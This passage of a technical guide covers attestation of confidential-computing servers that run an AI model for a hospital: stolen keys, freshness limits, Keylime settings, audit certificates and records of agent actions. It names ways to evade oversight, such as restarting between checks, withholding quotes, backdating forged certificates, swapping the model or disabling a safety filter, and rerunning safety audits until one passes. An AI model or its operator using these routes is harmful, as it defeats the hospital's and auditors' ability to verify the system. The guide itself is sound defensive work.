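- the private key for the service's TLS connections, whose certificate the issuing authority should revoke;
- passwords and access tokens for the hospital's storage;
- any key that software on the server derived from a hardware secret.

Encrypting the weights with a new key produces a different file, so the developer also has to publish a new digest before machines can start. But if the thief already decrypted the weights in November, the new key protects only later releases. The hospital should treat every record it sent to that server since 2 November as possibly disclosed.

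The same date is a reasonable starting point for withdrawing results. Someone could have forged any measurement or altered any summary between 2 and 20 November, so the verifier's owner marks those results as withdrawn and records why. The hospital can then have a doctor check the summaries or regenerate them on another server.

Results from before 2 November are harder to judge. The inspection shows that the board was absent that day, but someone could have stolen the key earlier, perhaps before the provider bought the processor. The hospital might keep the earlier results if the provider can document where the processor has been since it left the factory. The hospital also needs its own record of when each piece of evidence arrived, because a thief with the key can produce new evidence and date it to October.

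To return the TDX server to service, the verifier's owner could require all of these:

1. The provider removes the board, inspects every memory slot, and locks or seals the case.
2. Intel confirms in writing that the platform has a new certification key and that it has revoked the old certificates.
3. The server passes attestation under a new certificate, with a new nonce.
4. The provider agrees to regular inspections and to report any broken seal.

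The second condition may be impossible to meet. Elod asked Intel how to replace a leaked certification key, how long this takes, and whether an inspection followed by physical sealing would be enough, but no one has replied in the thread. If Intel can't confirm a new key, the provider should replace the processor. A Milan machine whose secret has leaked also needs a new processor, preferably of a later generation, because another Milan chip would have the same weakness.

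The provider must finish the inspection and seal the case before the server gets its new key. Otherwise, a second interposer could capture that key as well.

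## Setting lifetimes and judging running systems again

Blocking a stolen key or raising a minimum version changes the verifier's next verdict, but earlier verdicts stay in effect. At any moment, the example service's virtual machine holds a token valid for five minutes, the hospital has connections it opened hours ago, and the decrypted weights have been in memory since the last restart. Withdrawing trust from the machine means invalidating the token, closing the connections and removing the weights from memory, and no single party controls all three.

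### Evidence, result and access

| Duration | Starts when | Example | Who can enforce a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the evidence | The attester signs it | 8 seconds | The verifier, when it judges the evidence |
| Lifetime of the result | The verifier signs it | 5 minutes | The relying party, by checking the expiry time |
| Duration of a session | The relying party opens a connection | Up to 8 hours | The relying party, by closing the connection |
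| Time a released key stays usable | The key service sends the key | Until the machine restarts | Software on the machine, or whoever can stop the machine |

Access can outlast a short-lived token. If the hospital's software checks the token only when it opens a connection, a five-minute token can open an eight-hour session. RFC 9334 warns relying parties about this. The result has to be fresh enough at each later operation, not only when the relying party first appraises it. The hospital's software therefore has to keep checking the expiry time throughout the session, and the machine has to fetch new results while the connection is open.

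Once the key service has sent the key, it can no longer stop the system by refusing a request. One remedy is to treat the key as a lease. Every hour, the startup program must get the key service's permission to continue. If it doesn't, it erases the weights and stops. The RFC describes a similar arrangement for machines that malware has taken over, in which a timer in protected hardware forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results.

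A lease is effective against an operator who puts off updates, because the program that enforces it is part of the measured image. The lease can't help if an attacker has already used a flaw to copy the weights out of memory.

### How long a flawed machine can stay trusted

Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the TDX module. The longest time that the hospital might keep trusting an affected machine has four parts:

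1. Intel takes time P to publish a signed list that marks the module as out of date.
2. The verifier downloaded the old list just before that and uses it for up to time C, so it can still pass the machine just before P + C.
3. The result it issues then is valid for time R.
4. The hospital opens a connection just before the result expires and keeps it open for time S.

Therefore

longest exposure after publication = P + C + R + S

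Take hypothetical values of two days for P, one day for C, five minutes for R and eight hours for S. The total is 3 days, 8 hours and 5 minutes. Changing one value at a time shows which matter:

| Term | Starting value | Total with a shorter value | Total with a longer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication delay (P) | 2 days | 4 hours: 1 day 12 h 5 min | 1 year: 366 days 8 h 5 min |
| Age of cached collateral (C) | 1 day | 1 hour: 2 days 9 h 5 min | 30 days: 32 days 8 h 5 min |
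| Result lifetime (R) | 5 minutes | 1 minute: 3 days 8 h 1 min | 1 day: 4 days 8 h |
| Session or key lifetime (S) | 8 hours | 1 hour: 3 days 1 h 5 min | 30 days: 33 days 5 min |

Reducing the token's lifetime from five minutes to one shortens the 80-hour total by only four minutes. The publication delay and the cache make up nine-tenths of that total, and a verifier that follows Intel's 12-month default in effect sets P to at least a year. For the key service, S is roughly 30 days if the operator restarts the machine once a month and the key has no lease.

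The verifier's owner can avoid the two long delays from Intel's list and the cache by reading Intel's advisory and setting a minimum version by hand. If that takes four hours, the total delay falls to 12 hours and 5 minutes, most of it from the open session. If the hospital also checks the result before sending each record, it stops sending after 4 hours and 5 minutes.

A grace period can make up most of the total. The hospital's firmware rule allows 60 days from the day Intel publishes the list. This period overlaps with the cache delay, so only the longer one is added to the total. With the other values unchanged, the total becomes 62 days, 8 hours and 5 minutes.

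The sum is different when somebody alters the machine, because no one has to publish anything. If the verifier accepts evidence up to age A, the bound is A + R + S, provided that new evidence would reveal the change. With A at one minute, the bound is 8 hours and 6 minutes, nearly all of which is the session. Both bounds leave out the time before discovery, and an attacker may have known about the flaw for years.

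### Timers and events

A verifier can judge a machine again at fixed intervals or in response to an event. Fixed intervals set a known limit on the wait for a new judgement. An event can prompt one within seconds, but only if someone reports it, and an operator who starts an altered image won't report it.

In either case, the verifier can ask for new evidence or apply current rules to evidence it has kept:

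| Event | What stored evidence can show | What new evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intel publishes new collateral | Which machines lacked the fix when they last reported | Which have installed it since |
| The owner changes the policy | Whose verdict changes | Any claim that the old evidence did not contain |
| The developer withdraws release 7 | Which machines loaded it | Which have moved to release 8 |
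| The machine restarts | Nothing about the new start | What the machine loaded this time |
| The virtual machine moves to another host | Nothing about the new host | The new host's certificate and firmware versions |
| Someone reports a stolen key | Which past results relied on the key | Little, because the thief can forge it |

Judging stored evidence takes little compute. If each judgement takes 10 milliseconds, one processor core can judge 10,000 quotes in 100 seconds. A failure should prompt a request for new evidence before anyone disconnects the machine, since the operator may have installed the fix after the stored evidence was collected. A pass shows that the machine's state at the time of collection satisfies the new rules, but it must not extend the validity of an old result as though the evidence were new.

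Even uncompromised software in a virtual machine can miss a live migration. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a cloud provider can move a running TDX virtual machine, for instance to patch or replace the server it runs on. A helper virtual machine on each host checks both hosts against a migration policy, which includes the permitted security versions. The helpers then exchange keys for the transfer. The virtual machine being moved is not involved in these steps and does not detect them.

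The hospital therefore can't rely on the startup program to request a new quote after a move. The migration policy is also separate from the hospital's own, so it might permit a host that the hospital's verifier would refuse. The provider could send a notice after each move, but a timer is still necessary in case it doesn't.

The verifier can also miss a restart between two scheduled checks. The operator could start an altered image just after one check and return to the genuine image before the next. The runtime registers reset at each start, so the second quote would look normal. If the startup program generates a new key pair each time and puts the public key in the quote, the verifier can see that the key has changed and ask why the machine restarted. Checking at random times makes this riskier for the operator.

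### What runtime measurement adds

New evidence helps only if it contains new measurements. MRTD is fixed at launch, so it stays the same however often the verifier asks for it. If an attacker later breaks in and runs a new program, only a measurement taken after launch can record that.

Linux can take such measurements through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). When a program opens or runs a file that the IMA policy covers, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register with it. The verifier recalculates the register's value from the log, compares it with the one in the signed quote, and looks up each file hash in a list of accepted files. As with the RTMRs, an attacker who breaks in can't erase earlier entries.

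IMA, like the runtime registers in TDX, misses attacks on a running process that load no new file. IMA and its extensions also depend on a correct kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can undermine them, as *PDRIMA* (2025) points out in its review of earlier work.

It also doesn't measure weights in GPU memory. The startup program could hash the weights file again, but that would check only the copy on disk. If the file is 140 gigabytes and the program hashes 2 gigabytes a second, each check would also take 70 seconds.

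### Keylime and continuous attestation

Keylime is an open-source system for repeated attestation. An agent on each machine collects the IMA log and TPM quotes, a registrar records the machine's keys, and a verifier requests evidence and checks it. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the system supports only TPM-based attestation, so it can't check the example service's TDX quote directly. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes giving each confidential virtual machine a virtual TPM to overcome a similar limit on AMD machines.

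Continuous attestation can be fast when relying parties respond to a violation by automatically ending open sessions. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes using Keylime on rented physical servers that communicated over encrypted connections. Keylime detected a policy violation in under a second and told the other servers to stop trusting the affected machine's key. They then reset their connections to it, and the whole process took about three seconds.

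A team that installs Keylime and keeps its defaults won't necessarily get this protection. These defaults come from Keylime's *Configuration*:

| Setting | Default | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Time between quotes | 2 seconds | The verifier checks a responsive machine often |
| Request timeout and retries | 60 seconds, 5 retries | A silent machine may go unjudged for more than six minutes |
| Startup policy | "accept-all" | The verifier does not reject an altered startup sequence |
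| Revocation notices | Sent to agents; no web address set | An outside relying party such as the hospital hears nothing |
| Challenge lifetime when agents send evidence themselves | 1,800, presumably seconds | An operator could hold back a good quote for half an hour |

The six-minute figure applies when the first request and all five retries run to their full timeout, with growing waits in between. An operator who has altered the machine can block the requests to gain that time, whatever the interval between quotes. The owner should set a separate limit on how long the machine can go without responding.

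Keylime can also keep records for later investigation. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes a tamper-resistant log that stores a time series of the attestation policy and of the link between each TPM's permanent key and its attestation key. If someone compromises the registrar, investigators can use the log to identify which attestation records depended on a particular registration.

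### False alarms

Frequent checks against a long list of files produce false alarms. *PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises experiments with Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues, who found that unexpected operating system updates made honest machines fail the checks. Generating the policy dynamically reduced the problem, though the verifier still had to monitor the machines continuously. In a 2025 conference talk, *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, Sturmann and Peters of Red Hat also listed the handling of system updates, policy generation and hard-to-understand results among the gaps that hold back practical use.

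The order of the steps matters more than the choice of tool. The owner should first get the new files' hashes from the publisher, not from a machine that has just failed, then add them to the policy, and only then let machines install the update.

The example service avoids most of this problem because its disk is fixed by a hash in the kernel image. Updating the operating system requires a new image and a restart, so the verifier needs one new set of reference values instead of thousands of file hashes. A file that appears at runtime is therefore much more likely to be a sign of trouble.

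Frequent checks can produce many false alarms even when the error rate is tiny. A verifier that checks 10,000 machines every two seconds makes 432 million checks a day. One false alarm per million checks would mean 432 a day, compared with about three if it checked every five minutes. In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster, because an unexpected update reaches many machines at once.

### Working out a freshness limit from the task

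Most freshness limits are round numbers that someone chose, but Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) calculate one from a physical deadline in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*. In their example, an emergency vehicle approaches a junction and asks for a green light. A roadside computer decides whether to grant the request. The computer must itself pass attestation, because an attacker who altered it could grant any request.

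The vehicle is at distance d and travels at speed v, so the decision has at most D = d/v seconds. Let the vehicle make its request at t_r, the roadside computer decide at t_d, and the evidence it relies on date from t_a. F is the greatest age of evidence that the policy accepts. Two margins follow:

response margin = D − (t_d − t_r)

freshness margin = F − (t_d − t_a)

The system grants the request only if the computer's measurements are good and neither margin is negative. Otherwise, it reports one of three reasons: failed integrity, stale evidence or a late decision. An ordinary yes-or-no check would accept the stale evidence and would give the same refusal for failed integrity and a late decision.

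The researchers set F equal to D. Let L be the time from request to decision, and suppose the evidence was already φT seconds old when the request arrived, where T is the interval between quotes and φ is a fraction from 0 to 1. The request then passes if φT + L ≤ D. If Q is the value that 95% of measured decision times do not exceed, the vehicle must make its request at a distance of at least

d = v × (Q + φT)

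To measure Q, Nikou and colleagues combined a driving simulator with real attestation equipment: a small microcontroller for the vehicle, and a Linux computer with a TPM, IMA and Keylime for the roadside. In 50 trials without competing network traffic, a decision took 423 milliseconds on average, and Q was 559 milliseconds. Asking Keylime for the machine's status took only 33 milliseconds of the average. The formula gives these minimum distances:

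| Age of the evidence at the request | At 50 km/h | At 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 7.8 m | 17.1 m |
| 2 seconds, the most at the configured interval | 35.5 m | 78.2 m |
| 10 seconds, the most that the verifier tolerated | 146.7 m | 322.6 m |

They then tested 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age. With quotes every two seconds, 46 met the 95% standard. That number fell to 24 when quotes came every 10 seconds, and to 27 when they came every two seconds but every decision took five times as long. An operator can change the interval in a configuration file but may need new hardware or a better network to speed up decisions.

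However, the long distances in the table depend heavily on setting F equal to D, which the researchers acknowledge is a policy choice. The chance that someone altered the roadside computer in the last two seconds doesn't depend on an ambulance's speed. With a fixed F of three seconds, two-second-old evidence would pass, and the distance needed at 110 km/h would fall from 78 metres to 17. The method shows how an age limit and a deadline interact, but it doesn't provide the security reason for the age limit.

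Their result about error reports holds whatever the reason for the limit. If F is no longer than D and the evidence predates the request, every late decision also uses stale evidence. The system checks for staleness first, so it never reports lateness. An engineer might then shorten the interval between quotes when the real fault is a slow network. Setting F above D avoids this, as does requesting evidence after the vehicle makes its request.

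The numbers come from one pilot set-up, and the researchers calculated the age of the evidence from the interval because Keylime's timestamps were too coarse to measure it. D is also generous, since a real signal needs time to change safely. The agent, the verifier and the decision program all ran on the roadside computer, so an attacker who took over that computer could ignore a bad verdict. A deployment would need a separate verifier, or a signal controller that fetches the verdict itself.

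The hospital can base its limit on how many records it is willing to expose to an altered machine. If it sends 30 records a minute and will accept exposing at most 300, the evidence age, result lifetime and session time must add up to no more than 10 minutes. With one-minute evidence, five-minute results and a check before each record, about 180 records are at risk. If the hospital checks only when it opens an eight-hour session, about 14,580 are at risk.

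### Verifier outages

Short result lifetimes make the hospital depend more on the verifier. If each result lasts R minutes and the machine renews it every r minutes, the service can keep running for at least R − r minutes after the verifier goes down. That is three minutes for five-minute results renewed every two minutes, and 55 minutes for one-hour results renewed every five minutes.

In the firmware example, making results valid for one hour would add only 55 minutes to an exposure of more than three days. The longer lifetime would do more harm after an alteration. If the hospital checks before each record, the time at risk would rise from 6 minutes to 61, putting 1,830 records at risk when its limit is 300. Nine-minute results would use all of the 10 minutes that limit allows and, if renewed every two minutes, would cover a seven-minute outage. For longer outages, adding a second verifier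 is safer than extending the lifetime.

When a machine doesn't reply, the verifier can't determine whether the network failed or the operator is hiding a change. A test machine that should always pass helps distinguish the two. If the test machine fails too, the fault is probably in the verifier or its network. If only one machine doesn't reply, someone should check that machine first.

### Reappraising a whole fleet

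A new Intel recovery can change the verdict on thousands of machines at once. The verifier can first judge their stored evidence again, then ask for new evidence in batches from the machines that fail, starting with those that handle the most sensitive data.

Rate limits can slow recovery after an outage. When agents send evidence themselves, Keylime by default allows 50 new sessions a minute from one network address. This mode is meant partly for machines behind a firewall, which often share an address. If 10,000 machines sharing one address had to open new sessions after an outage, they would need at least 200 minutes. The owner should test a mass restart before relying on short lifetimes.

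*Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) proposes reducing the work by proving each part of a system separately and combining the proofs. When release 8 replaces release 7, the machine would make a new proof for the weights and reuse the proofs for the hardware, environment and software libraries. The proposal is mathematical and includes no experimental measurements. Reused proofs contain old measurements, so a verifier would need an age limit for each part. One version sorts the parts by hash, which loses the loading order that startup measurements rely on.

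Replacing the machines that fail usually takes longer than judging them. Suppose 100 servers need a firmware fix and the hospital's traffic requires 80, so the operator can take 20 offline at a time. If each group waits up to eight hours for sessions to end and then needs an hour to update and pass attestation, all five groups take up to 45 hours, or up to 10 hours if sessions are limited to one hour.

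### Warn, stop, drain, cut off

Cutting off every machine that fails a check would turn each bad update into an outage, while only sending warnings would leave altered machines in service. Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* describes actions that run automatically when a machine fails. The hospital could choose among four, according to the reason for the failure:

| Response | What the hospital does | When to use it |
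|---|---|---|
| Warn | Keeps using the machine while someone investigates | One missed check, or missing firmware fixes within the grace period |
| Stop new sessions | Lets current sessions continue but opens no more | Repeated missed checks while the last result is still valid |
| Drain | Moves traffic elsewhere by a deadline, then closes the remaining sessions | The grace period has ended, or the developer has replaced a release for ordinary reasons |
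| Cut off | Closes all connections and discards stored results | An unexpected measurement, a revoked key, a dangerous model fault, or no valid result |

Each of the first three responses needs a time limit after which the next begins automatically. Otherwise, an operator could keep an altered machine in service by answering just often enough to stay at "warn". For the example service, new sessions could stop after two missed renewals, and the machine would be cut off when its last result expires.

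The key service should refuse to issue a new key at every stage, including "warn". A machine that is already running can continue under its lease while someone investigates.

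## Keeping attested audits and records usable over years

Short lifetimes suit evidence about a running machine, but some evidence has to remain usable much longer. A developer may audit a model once inside a TEE and show the signed result to customers for years. A hospital may need to establish in 2030 what an AI agent did in 2027. An age limit is the wrong test for such evidence, which will be old whenever someone reads it.

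### Three claims about an old record

Someone who presents an old record may be making any of these claims:

| Claim | What supports it | What can undermine it later |
|---|---|---|
| The record existed by date t | An independent timestamp or log entry from t | Theft of the timestamping key, or a broken signature algorithm |
| A verifier would have accepted it on t | The firmware lists, revocation data, reference values and policy in force on t | Loss of those files |
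| A verifier would accept it today | The current versions of the same files | Any new flaw, revocation or rule |

Red Hat's proposal for Keylime checks a claim about a past date by replaying the stored evidence against the policy in force on that date, which should reproduce the original verdict. Auditors can also use the same evidence to answer questions that arise later, such as when a machine was first and last exposed to a newly published flaw.

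A verifier's acceptance of attestation evidence on a given date doesn't prove that the machine was sound that day, because an attacker may have been exploiting a flaw that was not yet public. In a dispute, it helps to separate what a careful verifier would have concluded at the time from what people have learned since.

### How audit certificates fit together

Imamura's Attestable Audit is for software whose source code the developer keeps secret. Two programs run in TEEs, and both are public, so anyone can work out their measurements. A builder compiles the source code and issues a build certificate. An auditor tests the same source code and issues an audit certificate. The tests might include feeding the program random inputs, scanning the code for known mistakes, or checking a formal proof. In simplified form, the certificates contain:

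build certificate = H(source), H(build settings), measurement of the built program

audit certificate = H(source), H(build settings), H(private extra input), audit settings, verdict

Each TEE hashes its list and puts the result in the report data of its attestation report, where live evidence would have a nonce. A verifier then takes three steps:

1. It works out the builder's and auditor's measurements from their public releases, and checks both reports.
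2. It checks that the certificates contain the same source digest and the same digest of the build settings.
3. It asks the running machine for new evidence and checks that the machine's measurement equals the one in the build certificate.

The certificates show only that a program with a certain digest passed, so in step 3 the verifier needs new evidence of which program a server is running now.

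The certificates have no nonce because each describes a finished computation and the developer reuses it for every deployment, so one customer's nonce would be no use to the next. *Confidential Computing Proofs* (Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues) similarly treats an attestation report as a proof that one party makes alone and anyone can check. The drawback is that the certificate doesn't show when the audit took place. This rarely matters for the verdict, since a matching digest means the file is the one that was audited.

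Auditing model weights doesn't require a builder, because the auditor can hash the weights file, run a benchmark on it, and sign the digest with the score. In the example service, the startup program measures the encrypted weights, but an auditor has to test the decrypted ones, so the two digests will never match. Once the startup program has the key, it can add a digest of the decrypted weights to RTMR3, and the hospital can compare that digest with the one in the audit certificate.

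Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on Python scripts inside Intel SGX and produces signed audit certificates. It doesn't implement the verifier's side, so the chain of checks exists only as a design.

### When a firmware fix forces a rerun

The reliability of an audit certificate depends on the machine that produced it. If a flaw leads to a TCB recovery and the maker stops accepting the old firmware, the certificate fails verification, and Imamura says the developer must run the audit again on an updated machine. With two recoveries a year and a strict policy, the developer could have to rerun the audit about six times for customers to use the certificate for three years.

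The developer also has to repeat the build, which can cause more trouble than the audit. Many build tools insert the current date or process files in a varying order, so the same source code gives a program with a different digest each time. The new build certificate would then contain a measurement that no running server has, and the operator would have to install the new build everywhere. A reproducible build gives exactly the same program from the same source code, so the developer can replace the build certificate while the servers keep running.

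Rerunning an audit requires everything that went into the original, including the private inputs and the exact versions of the tools. If an AI model reviewed the code or graded the answers, that model must also still be available. A developer who used a commercial model through an API may be unable to repeat the audit once the provider retires the model.

### Safety benchmarks inside enclaves

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran three benchmarks on a compressed version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 inside AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are Amazon's isolated virtual machines. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions so that only the enclave can decrypt them, and neither side has to show its files to the other. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score and its attestation in a transparency log.

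A second enclave serves the users. It downloads the audit's attestation from the log, includes it in its own, and shuts down if the weights it receives have a different hash. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, prompt, answer and audit score, which the user can keep and show to a regulator later.

The design sets no expiry date for an audit and no rule for repeating one. Schnabl and colleagues say their printed protocols leave out replay prevention and key rotation, which a real system would need. In their audit listing, the signature covers the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although their text describes the score as part of the attestation. An implementation should sign the score as well, because otherwise whoever publishes the result could change the score without invalidating the signature.

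Their results also show why a rerun can change the verdict. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave, and 52.6% and 48.6% on two ordinary servers. The researchers attribute such small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. With a pass mark of 50%, the same weights would have passed twice and failed once.

A developer could rerun an audit until it passes. Imamura warns that developers can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, and advises relying parties to specify the audit settings they require. If a benchmark's scores vary randomly between runs, relying parties should also specify the number of runs and how to combine the scores. The auditing program could log each run when it starts, so that the log includes abandoned runs.

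Cost affects how often a rerun is reasonable. At the speed Schnabl and colleagues measured, an audit that processes a million tokens would take 6.3 days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on an unprotected GPU. They expect GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

They also suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that people can decide later which attestation to trust. This helps when a certificate has to last, because a flaw in one maker's hardware would leave the others' certificates valid. However, every extra TEE holds a copy of the weights and the secret test questions, so a break in any of them could leak both.

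### Dates that survive a stolen key

A thief with a machine's attestation key can sign a new audit certificate and backdate it to last year. Its signature will be as valid as the one on a genuine certificate from that year. A verifier can tell the two apart only if someone else recorded the genuine certificate before the theft.

A timestamping authority can do this by signing the record's hash together with the current time. An append-only log can do it too, if outsiders keep dated copies of the log's signed top value. Both show the latest time at which somebody could have made the record. A nonce shows the earliest:

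nonce sent ≤ record signed ≤ timestamp issued

If the verifier sent the nonce at 10:00:00 and the authority issued the timestamp at 10:00:09, the machine signed the record within those nine seconds.

The timestamp has to cover the machine's signature as well as the content. In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, the machine gets the timestamp first and then signs the whole bundle, so the timestamp can't cover the signature. A dishonest official could write a false evaluation in March and have its hash timestamped, which requires no special key. If the official obtained the machine's attestation key in October, they could then sign a bundle containing the genuine March timestamp. Bicakci also puts each finished bundle in an append-only log, which would expose the backdating, provided the reader goes by the date of the log entry.

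Red Hat argues that stored TPM quotes need no such protection, since only the TPM can sign them. It adds that replayed copies would be detectable, because each quote contains a nonce and a reading from a timer that only counts up. This is right as long as the key stays in the TPM. Anyone who steals the key can forge quotes with new nonces and plausible timer readings, so the quotes should go into the log too.

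Timestamps depend on keys and algorithms that can also fail. Russinovich and colleagues point out that moving attestation to quantum-resistant signatures needs coordinated changes by many parties, and perhaps new hardware. An archive's owner can protect its records before that move is complete. While the old algorithms are still secure, the owner can hash all the records and their old timestamps into one tree and have the root hash timestamped with a newer algorithm. Even if someone can forge the old signatures ten years later, the new timestamp will show that the records existed before then.

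### One audit from certificate to dispute

Suppose the developer commissions an audit of how well release 8 reports drug doses for children. A neutral company hosts the auditing machine. Imamura recommends neutral hosting because cheap physical attacks such as TEE.fail would let a developer who hosted the machine forge certificates.

| Date | Event | Justified conclusion on that date |
|---|---|---|
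| 3 February 2027 | Release 8 passes, and the certificate enters a log | The certificate existed by today and is acceptable |
| 11 May 2027 | Intel publishes a flaw that lets a host alter the memory of the auditing machine | The certificate was acceptable in February but isn't now; someone may have used the flaw before today |
| 1 June 2027 | Release 8 passes again on the patched machine, and the new certificate enters the log | Release 8 has an acceptable certificate again |
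| 20 September 2027 | A thief copies the machine's attestation key, and nobody notices | Verifiers still accept the June certificate, and would also accept a forgery |
| 15 November 2027 | The host finds an interposer; the last clean inspection was on 6 September | Both certificates were in the log before the thief could have had the key, if the host can document where the processor has been since it left the factory; new reliance needs a rerun on another machine |
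| 6 March 2028 | A family disputes a summary that the service wrote on 14 April 2027 | The February certificate was acceptable on the day of the summary |

For the November discovery, the cut-off is 6 September, the date of the last clean inspection. Using the discovery date instead would mean accepting ten weeks of records that may have been forged.

Suppose the developer also presents a certificate in the dispute for an audit on drug interactions. The certificate is dated 10 February 2027 but was not logged until 2 December. It may be genuine, but anyone with the stolen key could have made it, so it has no value as evidence.

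The developer can fix this by rerunning the drug-interaction audit in March 2028. If the weights have the same digest as those the service used in April 2027, the new result applies to them too. But a rerun can't show that the service was running release 8 on 14 April, so the hospital also needs evidence from the service itself, stored at the time. Even if all of this is in order, the family may still be right, because a model that passes a benchmark can get an individual dose wrong.

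### Records of what an agent did

An auditor can repeat an audit because the weights still exist, but an agent's action happens once. Suppose the hospital lets an AI agent order medicines, and on 9 August 2027 the agent orders ten times the usual amount of a drug. A year later, the hospital and the agent's developer disagree about whether a pharmacist approved the order.

In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Anton Sokolov calls records of this kind Action Evidence Packages. Each package is a signed record of the action, who authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome, with hashes that link the entries.

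The signature on such a record shows which key signed it, but not what software was using the key. Sokolov points out that someone could swap the model for a cheaper one or turn off a safety filter, and the record would still be correctly signed. He proposes extending a TPM register with a hash of the outcome and having the TPM sign a quote over that register and the registers that describe the platform. If someone later edits the outcome, it will no longer match the quote.

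He gives the verdict in two parts. The first, taken from the record, is whether the action was authorised. The second, taken from the verifier, is whether the platform was "Attested", "Contested" or "Expired". The pharmacist may have approved the order while the platform was running altered software, and a single pass-or-fail verdict would hide that.

The demonstration leaves several problems for anyone who wants to rely on such records:

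- The platform registers held only stand-in values, so a changed model or a disabled filter would have left them the same. A real system also has to measure the agent's program, its model and its filters.
- Sokolov's reference value covered the outcome register too, but a verifier can't know in advance what an agent will do. It should instead recalculate the outcome register from the recorded outcomes and compare only the platform registers with reference values.
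- Sokolov suggests that binding the outcome settles whether it really occurred. It shows only that nobody changed the outcome after the software measured it. If the agent orders 100 boxes and its software records 10, the TPM will sign the hash of 10. The supplier's invoice is better evidence of the amount.
- He assumes that nobody can extract the attestation key, so the records need outside timestamps in case someone does.

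The linked hashes reveal when an entry has been removed from the middle of the record, but an operator can still remove entries from the end undetected. The agent's software can limit this by sending the latest hash to an outside log every ten minutes. The operator can then rewrite at most the last ten minutes without being caught, and a missing log entry shows that something stopped.

A live verifier compares each quote with the current session's nonce, but a verifier that checks the August order in 2028 has to compare the quote with the nonce issued in August. Otherwise, it will reject every genuine record as a replay.

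### What to store with each record

| Item | Why the archive needs it |
|---|---|
| The evidence, and the data behind any hash in it | An audit certificate's report data is only a digest, which reveals nothing without the original list |
| The nonce, and when the verifier sent it | It shows the earliest time of signing |
| A timestamp or log proof that covers the signature | It shows the latest time of signing |
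| Certificates and the device identifier | They are needed to check the signature and to find every record from a machine whose key leaks |
| Firmware lists, with their recovery numbers and digests | Intel's lists expire after 30 days, and Intel may correct a list without changing its number |
| Revocation lists and signed OCSP replies | A reply obtained today doesn't show what the authority would have answered then |
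| Reference values, including forbidden ones | The publisher may have withdrawn them since |
| The policy and the verifier build | A different version may give a different verdict |
| For audits, the weights or source code, test data, tools, grading model and settings | The developer can't repeat the audit without them |

To judge old evidence, the verifier should use the stored files and set its clock to the date in question. Ignoring expiry dates would be easier, but the verifier would then also accept a list that had already expired by that date.

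The evidence takes little space. According to Russinovich and colleagues, a compressed AMD SEV-SNP report is about 640 bytes, and a laptop can check one in 13 milliseconds. A million records would take up about 640 megabytes, and the laptop could recheck them all in under four hours. The archive can store each firmware list and policy once and refer to it by its digest.

Sensitive records should stay out of public logs, which need only hashes. But a hash doesn't hide a short or predictable text, because anyone could hash a guess such as "order approved" and look for a match. The software should therefore add a random value to each record before hashing it and store that value with the record.

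Who keeps the archive also matters. Bicakci prefers an independent custodian because an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved models that others use to check its work. A developer that keeps the only copy of its own audit certificates has the same conflict.

### Keeping, rerunning or withdrawing a certificate

| What has happened | Audit certificate | Agent's action record |
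|---|---|---|
| Time has passed and nothing else has changed | Keep | Keep |
| A published flaw could have altered the computation | Keep as history, and rerun before anyone relies on it again | Keep, note the flaw, and look for outside confirmation |
| A published flaw could only have crashed the machine | Keep, and let the policy exempt it from a rerun | Keep |
| A thief took the key, and the record was in the log before the earliest possible theft | Keep as history, and rerun on another machine | Keep |
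| A thief took the key, and no outside party had recorded it before then | Withdraw, and rerun | Treat as unproved unless other records confirm it |
| The auditing or recording program had a bug that could affect the result | Withdraw, and rerun with the fixed program | Mark the affected fields as unreliable |
| The weights or source code have changed | Keep for the old version, and audit the new one | Keep |
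| The relying party now requires a harder test | Keep for the old test, and run the new one | Keep |
| A rerun fails by more than the agreed tolerance | Withdraw, and tell everyone who relied on it | Not applicable |

An issuer should withdraw a certificate by adding a dated entry to the log with the reason, and leave the original in place. A court or regulator may later ask what the hospital could have known on the day it sent a record, and deleting the certificate would remove evidence needed to answer. Verifiers have to check the log for withdrawals whenever they accept an old certificate, since withdrawal doesn't change the certificate.
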